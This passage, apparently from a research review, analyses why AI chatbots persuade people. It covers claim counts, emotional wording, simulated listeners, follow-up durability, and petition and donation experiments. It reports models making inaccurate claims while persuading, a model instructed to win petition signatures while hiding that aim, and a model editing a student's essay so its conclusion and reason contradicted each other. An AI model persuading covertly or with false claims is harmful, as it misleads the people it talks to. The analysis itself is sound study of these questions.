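The total includes inaccurate claims, so an accurate claim is worth *a* points and an inaccurate one *a* + *b*. A positive *b* would mean that inaccurate claims persuade people more than accurate ones. The researchers found no significant positive *b* in any of the three studies. They conclude that the inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims rather than the reason the models are persuasive. Even so, a *b* of zero would mean that inaccurate claims persuade people as much as accurate ones.

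A person can reason well and still be persuaded by a false claim. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that injuries fell by a fifth in towns that lowered the speed limit but not in similar towns that kept it. She is right to favour the lower limit more, even if the chatbot invented the towns. If she made a mistake, it was trusting the chatbot. The argument is bad because its premise is false, but she can't discover that during a 14-minute chat without looking it up.

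This partly supports the psychologist Tom Stafford, whose commentary appears in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. He argues that if facts are what persuade people, that is good news about how reasonable people are. His conclusion holds if people are responding to what the facts imply. Irrelevant claims would test this better than false ones, because a listener can notice irrelevance without looking anything up. The fact-checking procedure rates accuracy but not relevance.

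### Three reasons why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish between them:

- Each claim may add a little to the case.
- A larger number of claims may make it more likely that a person hears the argument she is most receptive to.
- People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

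The diminishing returns don't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three can produce them. If a model gives its best reasons first, later ones add less. Under the second explanation, suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of mattering to a particular listener. The chance that at least one of *n* claims matters to her is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Doubling from 37 to 74 adds only 13 percentage points. A long list may also stop looking more impressive after the first dozen items.

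The third explanation comes from older research on persuasion. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest that if strong cases have usually come with longer and more detailed arguments, people may learn the rule that "length implies strength" and apply it without examining the content. As evidence, they cite a 1984 paper by Petty and Cacioppo, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*.

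Petty and Cacioppo ran two experiments. In the first, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones increased agreement among students the issue didn't affect, but not among students it did. In the second, students read three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. The number of arguments made more difference to the uninvolved students, and their quality made more difference to the involved ones.

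*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* states that a variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much people think. The number of claims could do all three. It could change how much people think because a rapid stream of facts may leave them too little time to examine any of them. Gong and colleagues list the number of premises under appeals to reason in their scoring tool, but note that less involved audiences may treat it as a sign of strength.

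How much of the persuasion to credit to argument depends on which explanation is right. If every claim adds a reason, the effect of claim density is due to argument, though false claims make those arguments worse than they appear. If people are persuaded only by the one claim that matters to them, the effect is still due to argument, but the 0.30 points per claim would be an average of many claims with no effect and a few with a large one. If the number of claims itself impresses people, the effect is due to a cue. The models would then be persuading with material that looks like evidence, and some of the 44% would have nothing to do with reasoning.

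In that case, people would be relying on a poor cue, the number of claims. Like any advocate who picks facts to suit a side, an AI given the information prompt can produce dozens of claims for whichever side the researchers assign, so the number of claims is weak evidence of whether the policy is good.

Two existing results help in choosing between these explanations, though neither settles the question. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. If making many claims works mainly by raising the chance of finding the right one, this information should have helped considerably. But personalization added only 0.43 points on average across all the methods they tried (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). That counts somewhat against the second explanation. However, models without the information could still learn people's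 reasons during the chat, and models with it may have used it badly.

In the expert-human experiments, the AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The cue explanation predicts this difference because people who know little are less able to judge the arguments, but the first explanation also predicts it because a larger share of the AI's facts would have been new to them.

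Researchers could separate the three by controlling which claims people read. Everyone would read a written case for the same policy, made up of true claims, in one of four versions:

| Version | If each claim adds a reason | If one claim has to fit the person | If number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 relevant claims | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 10 relevant and 20 irrelevant claims | No gain | No gain | Gain |
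| 30 relevant claims | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| 3 claims chosen to answer the person's own reasons | Loss | Little or no loss | Loss |

The version with 20 irrelevant claims matters most, because only the cue explanation predicts that it will beat the baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two versions, the study would need about 1,570 people in each, assuming, as before, that opinions vary by 20 points after adjustment. The researchers should also ask people beforehand how much the issue matters to them. If Petty and Cacioppo's results carry over to AI-written text, the irrelevant claims will persuade mainly those who don't much care.

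## Word lists, model judges and simulated listeners

Researchers could count claims in hundreds of thousands of messages because they used a model to read them. They can measure emotional wording, hedging and storytelling just as easily. They can also ask a model which of two arguments is more convincing, or have one model try to persuade another. None of these methods measures a change in a person's opinion, so other evidence has to show whether their results apply to human persuasion.

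### How a program scores emotion

The simplest tool is a lexicon, a list of words with scores, such as the one Rocklage and colleagues used. A program that averages the scores of the listed words would give "The new limit is wonderful and the crossing is perfect" 5.85 for emotionality, from "wonderful" (6.98) and "perfect" (4.72). It would give 6.98 both to "The new limit is not wonderful", which is lukewarm, and to "The mayor called the limit 'wonderful', but injuries rose", where the enthusiasm is the mayor's.

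A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. It can use context, so it may learn that "not wonderful" isn't praise, but it can fail on texts unlike its training examples. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, found no suitable collection of English arguments labelled with specific emotions, so they trained their classifiers on people's descriptions of events that had made them feel emotions such as fear, guilt and joy. When applied to arguments, these classifiers gave the labels disgust and guilt or shame to a comment that called another user's thinking "very dumb". The writer shows no sign of guilt, though the comment might make its target feel ashamed. A label like this doesn't distinguish between what a writer feels and what a reader is meant to feel.

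Quensel and colleagues identified hedges using a word list with some grammar rules. One argument about flu vaccines contains the words "I do not believe they should be mandatory". Their program counted both "believe" and "should" as hedges, but the sentence is a firm rejection of mandatory vaccination.

### Stories and hedges in human arguments

Researchers used such measures early on to compare human and AI writing. Carrasco-Farre (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, analysed arguments from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models' arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary than the human ones and used more moral language, but did not differ significantly in emotional content. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reviews this work alongside a 2023 study by Bai and colleagues, which found model-written arguments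 more logical and factual than human ones.

These results come from models that are now several generations old, and they can't show which features persuaded anyone. If two sets of texts are equally persuasive, moral language may have helped the models as much as complexity hurt them, or neither may have mattered. Carrasco-Farre treats complexity as a measure of "cognitive effort", but it is a property of the text and doesn't show how hard anyone thought, since a reader can skim a complicated argument or think hard about a simple one.

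Quensel and colleagues linked text features to an outcome, using two existing collections of human arguments:

| | Debate arguments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | About 5,300 | 11,567 |
| Outcome | Share of raters who would recommend the argument for a speech | Whether the comment changed the mind of the person who started the discussion |
| Texts with a personal story | 0.8% | 19.8% |
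| Association with a story | Rating 0.18 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Odds of success 15% higher |
| Association with each extra hedge | Rating 0.011 lower | Odds of success 3% higher |
| Variation explained by the full model | 3.96% | 1.36% |

Stories and hedges were associated with lower ratings in debates but with success on Reddit. This may be partly because raters had to say whether a friend preparing a speech should use the argument "as is", and it would be hard for the friend to present someone else's childhood memory as her own. The debate organizers had also told people to keep their arguments impersonal. When Quensel and colleagues included several features and their interactions in one model, stories were associated with better outcomes in both collections.

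The result for hedges on Reddit is also ambiguous, because the 3% refers to the raw number of hedges. Longer comments usually contain more hedges, and the analysis didn't include length among its 16 features. Longer comments may also have offered more reasons, which could explain the result.

Fear was associated with stronger arguments in both collections, and disgust and guilt with weaker ones. Quensel and colleagues suggest that appeals to shared worries help an argument while emotional attacks on opponents harm it. But classifiers can also label an argument with fear because of its content. One debate argument with a perfect rating warns that gambling addicts face bankruptcy, jail, divorce and suicide, and the classifiers labelled it with fear and sadness. Those consequences are its reasons for banning gambling, so its high rating could reflect how bad the predicted outcomes are, which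 Areni and Lutz would call valence, rather than any emotional wording.

### How small is 4%?

These results don't show that emotion, stories and hedges together account for 4% of what makes an argument good.

For one thing, a feature can matter a great deal in the texts that have it and still explain very little overall. If a share *p* of texts has the feature, and it raises the outcome by *d* standard deviations, it explains about

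*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

of the variation. Suppose a personal story improved an argument by a full standard deviation, which is a huge effect. With stories in only 0.8% of the debate arguments, they would explain just 0.8% of the variation. If half the arguments had contained one, the same effect would explain 25%.

Errors in the labels usually lower the figure further, and so do effects that cancel out, as when fear helps one argument and hurts another. The unexplained 96% includes the topic, what the raters already believed and chance, so it isn't a measure of reasoning. Some of the 4% may not be an effect of the features, since people who know a subject well may both write about it differently and have better arguments.

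Quensel and colleagues warn against comparing the 1.36% directly with the 3.96%, because the 1.36% is a "pseudo-R²", which measures how much the features improve predictions of a yes-or-no outcome. If it is the common McFadden version, it is about as informative as a rule that correctly predicts a comment's success 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That prediction is still weak, but less negligible than "1.36%" makes it sound.

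### What models write without being asked to persuade

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, counted the persuasive techniques models used when answering ordinary requests for advice or information. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations into opening questions. One model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and another answered. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

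Although the models were not told to persuade, all but 3 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was "logical appeal", in 69% of replies, followed by framing, in 34%. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Among 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63% contained a technique and 23% contained a logical appeal. People appealed to negative emotions more often than the models did, by about 10 percentage points.

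These frequencies depend heavily on what counts as persuasion. Someone who asks why the sky is blue wants an explanation, and a good explanation may well look like a logical appeal. The frequencies also depend on length. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing a technique, 27% of three-sentence comments and 88% of twenty-sentence replies would contain at least one. A chatbot that writes long replies will seem to persuade more often, even if its sentences are no more persuasive than a person's.

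Rare techniques are also hard to label. Before using Gemini, two experts labelled 53 model replies. Their agreement was 0.85 across all decisions but only 0.60 when rare and common techniques counted equally, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the models' logic and evidence correspond to the central route of the elaboration likelihood model, and people's emotional appeals to the peripheral route. But a statistic persuades through the central route only if the listener examines it, rather than merely being impressed that there is one. The researchers also caution that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message is persuasive. Google DeepMind's work supports this caution, because its counts of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success with people.

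Telling the models to persuade raised logical appeals to 77% of replies and cut invitations to reflect from about 21% to 4%. The counts are more useful here because they show how an instruction altered the text. They can reveal a bundled treatment, one that changes several features at once, before anyone runs an experiment on people.

*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' responses to instructions to use emotional or rational arguments on issues such as abortion and climate change. The researchers counted words with LIWC, a program that sorts words into psychological categories. As expected, the emotional instruction produced more emotional words, but it also produced more all-or-none words and more expressions of certainty. A researcher who compared the persuasive effects of the two instructions would therefore be varying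 both emotion and absolutist language.

The same study shows that a word category may not measure what its name suggests. Text written under the emotional instruction scored highest on nearly all the categories that the researchers had chosen as signs of rational persuasion, including "insight". They conclude that asking for emotion can enhance cognitive complexity. However, LIWC's insight category includes words such as "think" and "feel", so an emotional appeal like "Think how you'd feel if it were your child" scores well on it. Words about causes, arguably a better sign of reasoning, were more common under the rational or the neutral instruction in most models.

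### Editing that adds emotion

Models also change the tone of text that people have written. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after expert feedback. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and feedback, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

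The students' revisions typically changed the density of emotional words by less than 5%. Model revisions raised it by 37–54% for positive words and 24–38% for negative ones. These figures don't support the rough doubling claimed in the paper's introduction. The models also used more of the formal vocabulary that LIWC counts as analytic, so the essays they revised scored higher on both emotion and analysis.

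Some of the rise in emotional density could come from deletion. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% and words such as "the" and "this" by 25–50%. If a 100-word passage has 10 emotional words and a model removes 15 of these small words without replacing them, emotional density rises from 10% to 11.8%, a relative increase of 18%. But the models also used far more adjectives, so deletion probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

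Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether readers found the revised essays more persuasive. Their examples are more useful as a warning about counterfactual rewrites. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America isn't ready for them. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. The edit made the conclusion more confident but reversed the reason for it, so the two now contradicted each other.

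### Models as judges of convincingness

Researchers can ask a model for a verdict instead of counting words. Chen and Eger had 11 models compare the same pairs of arguments that their human readers compared. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to GPT-4o. Each model judged every pair five times, and the majority verdict counted.

Overall, the models resembled people. Changing the emotion left 48% to 68% of their verdicts unchanged, and in all but one model, emotion helped more often than it hurt. But the models were poor at predicting the human verdict on a particular pair, or whether emotion had helped a particular argument. Even with each model's best prompt, their F1 scores, averaged over the three possible answers, were between 0.32 and 0.49, and random answers would score around 0.33.

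Both results can be true because matching totals don't show agreement on individual cases. Suppose emotion makes no difference to people's verdicts in 58% of cases, helps in 24% and hurts in 18%. A model that gave these three answers at random in the same proportions would match the human totals, but it would agree with people in 0.58² + 0.24² + 0.18², or about 43%, of cases.

The models may be somewhat better than their scores suggest, because the human verdicts were noisy and no judge could match them all. A fair comparison would set the models' scores against how well one group of readers predicts another group's majority verdict.

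The wording of the prompt also affected the ratings. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 and the smallest model rated emotion as hurting arguments more often than helping them. Changing one example could therefore reverse such a model's overall ratings of emotional arguments.

### When the listener is a model

A model can also play the person being persuaded. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to change one another's answers on knowledge questions and matters of opinion. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Messages that included this reasoning were more persuasive, so the researchers replaced the reasoning with other material to find out why.

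| Added to the persuader's message | Listeners who adopted its answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Real reasoning added 19.5 points and padding added 16.0, about four-fifths as much. The last row shows that content mattered as well as length. Another model's reasoning lowered the rate by 14 points, presumably because it often contradicted the persuader's answer. If the listeners had responded only to length, it should have worked about as well as padding. Length and content interact here, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them, and four-fifths of it can't simply be credited to length.

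Human listeners would surely react differently. Someone who received a page of random text would conclude that the chatbot was broken. A campaign that tested its messages only on models like these might wrongly conclude that random text persuades people nearly as well as an argument.

The result also depends on how researchers set up the listener. On knowledge questions where messages included the persuader's reasoning, letting the listening model reason before answering lowered the rate at which it switched answers by an average of 10.4 points. Telling models to check the message for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims also made them harder to persuade. Zhao and colleagues note that a switched answer may not reflect a lasting change of belief.

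Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, examined what happens inside a model when persuasion changes its answer. They chose multiple-choice questions that models from four families answered correctly, then added a passage supporting a wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. To find the components responsible, they ran the model on the persuasive version but replaced one component's output with its output from a neutral version. If this made the model more confident in the right answer, that component had carried some of the passage's effect.

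Most of the recovery came from a few attention heads, components that select which earlier parts of a text the model draws on. These heads copy whichever answer option they attend to. Heads in earlier layers pick up keywords from the persuasive passage ("Nigeria" in Sun and colleagues' example), and the passage then redirects the copying heads to the wrong option.

This is stronger evidence than a word count because the researchers intervened on each step. But a country's name isn't emotional language, and all three kinds of appeal can contain it. The models may have switched because the passage drew attention to the wrong option, regardless of the reasons or feelings it expressed. Sun and colleagues also traced the mechanism only where persuasion succeeded, so their result explains how a model switches rather than which appeal works best. Picking another letter is also quite different from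 a person's support for a speed limit moving from 45 to 56.

### A perfectly rational listener

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a listener that responds only to relevant information, not to rhetoric. People and OpenAI's o3 played a game in which they had to persuade this bot to choose one of three policy proposals. The bot valued some outcomes more than others and lacked four facts about the proposals. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

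In a simplified example with invented scores, the persuader wants the bot to choose proposal A. The bot picks whichever proposal scores highest given what it knows.

| Proposal | At the start | After two well-chosen facts | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two useful facts are an advantage of A and a drawback of C. The other two are advantages of B, so a persuader who tells the bot everything loses. More information helps only if the persuader chooses it to suit what the listener values and already knows.

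When o3 could see the bot's values and knowledge, it did very well, but it did no better than chance when it had to find them out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people, who either played a role with assigned values or gave their own opinions. With these listeners, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although its lead was significant only when it could see information about the listener.

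When the listener's values were hidden, results with the bot would have predicted the wrong winner with people. Moore and colleagues infer that o3 can persuade people without planning around what they think, for example through rhetoric. That would explain the difference, since people respond to rhetoric and the bot can't. But people are also more cooperative than the bot, and may have mentioned what they cared about without being asked, which would have given o3 the information it had failed to request. So the difference between people and the bot doesn't measure how much rhetoric persuades people.

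### Using the tools alongside people

A simulated listener would be more useful if it could predict how far a given message will move people. Even a good record of prediction would not make it reliable for separating argument from emotion, though. The table compares the invented human results used earlier for the four messages with a simulated listener's predictions:

| Message | People | Simulated listener |
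|---|---|---|
| Weak, plain | 2 | 2 |
| Weak, emotional | 4 | 3 |
| Strong, plain | 6 | 6 |
| Strong, emotional | 12 | 7 |

The predictions have a correlation of 0.91 with the human results and rank the messages correctly, so a campaign that wanted only the best message could rely on them. But emotion adds 1 point with either argument in the simulation, while in people it adds 2 points with the weak argument and 6 with the strong one. Averaged over the two orders in which emotion and the stronger argument can be added, emotion accounts for 4 of the 10 points gained in people (40%) and 1 of the 5 gained in the simulation (20%).

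Zhao and colleagues' tests show this risk in practice, since the models gave padding a weight that people almost certainly would not. The reverse error is also possible. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) concerns emotional manipulation, and Poungpeth and colleagues cite it on the power of models to influence beliefs without instructions to persuade. A simulated listener with no stake in the outcome might miss much of that influence.

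Screening texts is a safer use of these tools. A model can check thousands of rewrites for a reversed reason or a missing "perhaps", and word counts can show whether an instruction to add emotion also added certainty. People should also check a sample of the rejected texts. If the screening tends to discard the most emotional rewrites, for instance, an experiment on the remaining texts will underestimate the effect of emotion.

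Researchers can also correct a model's predictions with a smaller human experiment. Suppose a model predicts that emotional wording adds 1.0 point on average across 5,000 arguments. The researchers test a random 200 of these on people. For those 200, the model predicted an average effect of 1.2 points, but the measured effect was 3.2, so the model was 2.0 points too low. Adding 2.0 to the overall prediction of 1.0 gives a corrected estimate of 3.0 points.

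How many participants this saves depends on how well the model predicts individual responses. If its predictions have a correlation of *r* with those responses, and additional predictions cost almost nothing, the number of people needed falls by a fraction of at most about *r*². That is a quarter of participants at a correlation of 0.5 but only 9% at 0.3, where an experiment that needed 3,136 people to detect an interaction would still need more than 2,800.

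## Follow-ups and real behaviour as indirect tests

Follow-up surveys measure whether an opinion lasts, and real decisions measure whether people act on it. Petty and Cacioppo predict that when people change an opinion through careful thought, the new opinion will last longer and they will be more likely to act on it than when they change it because of a cue.

Suppose two people come to support a 20-mile-an-hour limit after talking with a chatbot. One weighed a comparison between towns and thought about the traffic on her own street, and months later she can work out her view again from either reason. The other just liked how sure the chatbot sounded, so once he forgets the conversation, he has nothing to support his opinion.

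If the prediction is right, a lasting change of opinion is evidence of careful thought. The strength of this evidence depends on how often cues also produce lasting changes. Suppose 50% of changes caused by careful thought last a month, as do 30% of changes caused by cues. If both kinds are equally common, learning that a change lasted a month raises the probability that careful thought caused it from 50% to only 62.5%.

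### How much of the effect remains

In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' election experiments.

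The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated them again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4). The follow-up was not preregistered.

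The fading seems to slow over time. If an effect shrank to 39% of its size every month, less than 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained after a longer period. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The averages don't show whether everyone kept about a seventh of their change or one person in seven kept all of it. The second would fit the theory better, since a minority may have thought carefully while the rest relied on cues.

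Two smaller studies found no fading after two weeks, but neither gives a precise estimate. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued about moral judgments, and an index measured how far people moved in its direction. The effect relative to a neutral chatbot was 0.107 immediately and 0.128 two weeks later. The later comparison included only about 45 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.004 to 0.25, so the effect could have almost vanished or more than doubled.

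*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found the same gain in humility scores after 14 days as immediately after the dialogue, though the data would also fit a loss of up to half that gain. The persistence is consistent with "cognitive processes beyond transient activation", as the paper says, but people might also have remembered how they had described themselves and repeated their answers.

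Conspiracy beliefs best fit the prediction that persuasion based on evidence lasts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the reduction in belief had not faded after two months. Their later experiments, in *Just the facts*, showed that the effect depends largely on counterevidence. But the topic may also explain why the effect lasted. People rarely hear new arguments about an old assassination, while anyone who follows the news regularly hears new ones about taxes or immigration.

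### What a lasting effect rules out

Some participants in these experiments may have answered carelessly or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that neither explanation easily accounts for effects that last for months. Careless answers add random noise, which is unlikely to favour the AI's side twice, months apart. Someone who moved a slider to be polite would have to remember at the follow-up which way to move it, and still want to be polite.

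The AI's remaining advantage over humans is even harder to attribute to a wish to please the researchers. Participants had not been told whether their partner was a person or an AI, so such a wish should have raised the AI's and the humans' effects about equally.

*Just the facts* provides further evidence against the politeness explanation. In the version where the chatbot could not use facts or reasoning, it still told people that the conspiracy theory was false and tried to change their minds. These participants could guess what the researchers hoped for as easily as those in the standard conversation. A revised version of the paper finds that their belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 after the standard conversation. On this evidence, politeness explains at most about a third of the standard effect.

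But an effect that lasts until the follow-up shows only that politeness and carelessness don't explain all of the original effect. If 5 of the AI's original 12.9 points were politeness that ended with the session, the real effect was 7.9 points, and the 1.9 points left at the follow-up are 24% of it rather than 14%. We can't tell from the follow-up how many of the 11 lost points were real changes of opinion that later faded.

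### Why it doesn't prove reasoning

Opinions based on cues can also last. A person who supports a policy because the chatbot sounded expert may tell a friend about her new view, notice news stories that support it and later defend it with reasons she didn't have at first. She may also forget the conversation but keep a vague sense that the policy is a good idea.

Fading also doesn't prove that people failed to reason. The AI argued for one side and gave mostly facts that favoured it. Someone who weighed those facts carefully should become less convinced when she later hears good arguments for the other side. People also forget facts they understood at the time, and someone who remembers only that she once heard a convincing case can reasonably hold the opinion less firmly.

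A much better test would compare how long opinion changes last after emotional and evidence-based conversations, but none of these follow-ups reports that comparison.

### Long messages and the time to object

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to argue back. A rough calculation helps in judging this. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, one of the AI's 294-word messages takes about 73 seconds to read. A debater's 54-word message takes about 14 seconds, but the next one took around 95 seconds to write, and the listener had nothing to do in that time except think about the conversation. Someone talking to the AI could still take time before replying, but had no similar wait between messages.

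The AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5% of theirs. If people had examined the AI's messages less carefully than the humans', the AI's effect should have faded faster.

This is weak evidence that people examined the AI's messages just as carefully. The confidence interval for the humans' later effect runs from a slight reversal to 26% of the original 7.3 points, so the AI could easily have kept a smaller share of its effect than the humans did. The AI also started with a larger effect, and the two groups heard different arguments.

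*Just the facts* tested the effect of length by randomly assigning some participants to a chatbot that gave shorter replies. This chatbot wrote 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the standard version, and made about a third fewer claims. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the shorter replies and 10.9 with the standard ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that short replies reduced the effect by more than about 1.5 points. However, the shorter replies still averaged nearly 200 words each and appeared faster than a person could type them. The experiment measured belief only immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether shorter messages produce longer-lasting opinions.

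### Signing a real petition

Changing a rating commits people to nothing, so researchers have also asked them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked with a model about one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The model's task was to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

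After conversations averaging about seven minutes, participants could sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Politeness is a less likely explanation for these signatures because people gave their details to a campaigning organization, not to the researchers.

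In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. It also raised donations to the organization by 4.9% of the bonus participants could donate from. People clicked slightly more often in a dull task that earned money for the organization, but this result depended on one petition, about child poverty. In the second experiment, with 9,950 people, petition signing rose by 19.7 points.

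The second experiment compared eight strategy prompts, one of which, unlike those in *Levers*, asked for emotion directly.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Choose freely among the tactics below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
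| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid imagery and talk of injustice | 16.2–20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2–20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Ask the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2–20.6 |
| Impact information | Show how individual actions lead to measurable results | 16.2–20.6 |
| Issue information | Present facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

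If the groups were equal in size, the four prompts in the middle averaged about 19 points. An instruction to arouse emotion therefore got more people to sign than a chat about recycling did, and somewhat more than an instruction to present facts about the issue. But outrage at an injustice may include a reason to sign, so this prompt, like the storytelling prompt in *Levers*, doesn't isolate the effect of feeling.

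The two information prompts show why "information" is too broad a category here. Someone who already thinks that pigs suffer on farms may not need more evidence. She may instead doubt that one more signature will make any difference, and a fact about what past petitions achieved would address that doubt. Both kinds of fact can be checked, but the one about petitions gives her a reason to sign rather than a reason to believe that pigs suffer.

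### Changing minds and getting people to act

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight prompts in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

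The issue-information prompt shows the difference most clearly. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but it raised signing by 12 points, about the same as the 13 points for the others. In the second, it was among the best prompts for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across conditions, people's ratings of how much they had learned correlated at about 0.86 with the change in support but at about −0.15 with the effect on signing.

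The two low correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 15 and 8 data points. The usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Noise in the estimated effects would also pull the correlations towards zero. In the first experiment, signing may hardly have varied between prompts, so there may have been little for opinions to correlate with. The results support the claim that a prompt that changes minds can't be assumed to produce action too, but they don't establish that changing minds and producing action are unrelated.

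Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't contradict Petty and Cacioppo's prediction, which concerns whether a person acts on her own opinion. For example, two chatbots could each talk with 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a petition. The first gives evidence and changes the minds of 20 opponents, but none of them gets round to signing. The second changes nobody's mind but persuades 20 supporters to sign now instead of later. The first chatbot changes more opinions but gets fewer signatures, even though everyone who signs agrees with the petition.

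In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among those who did. They compare this to the distinction between persuading voters and mobilizing them. To test whether people persuaded by evidence are more likely to act than people persuaded by emotion, a study would need to compare signing rates among former opponents whose opinions changed by the same amount, some because of evidence and others because of an emotional appeal.

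### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth expert-human experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants talked by text with a canvasser, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers prompted Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, the tactic listed above as impact information.

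Canvassers raised donations from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with canvassers. Even if each of the extra donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 of the 14.7 pence, so most of the difference came from larger gifts.

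About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could donate again. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0), so Claude had probably lost at least two-thirds of its advantage. The second donation is an imperfect measure of whether people still cared about the charity, because some may have thought they had already done their share.

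Participants also answered fourteen questions about their partner, two for each of the seven tactics listed in the table under the mega prompt, which are ways a conversation might lead someone to give. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all fourteen questions, including the two about emotional activation.

Someone who found a conversation convincing may agree with almost any favourable statement about it, so these seven results are not evidence for seven explanations. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, all seven results show only that people found Claude more convincing.

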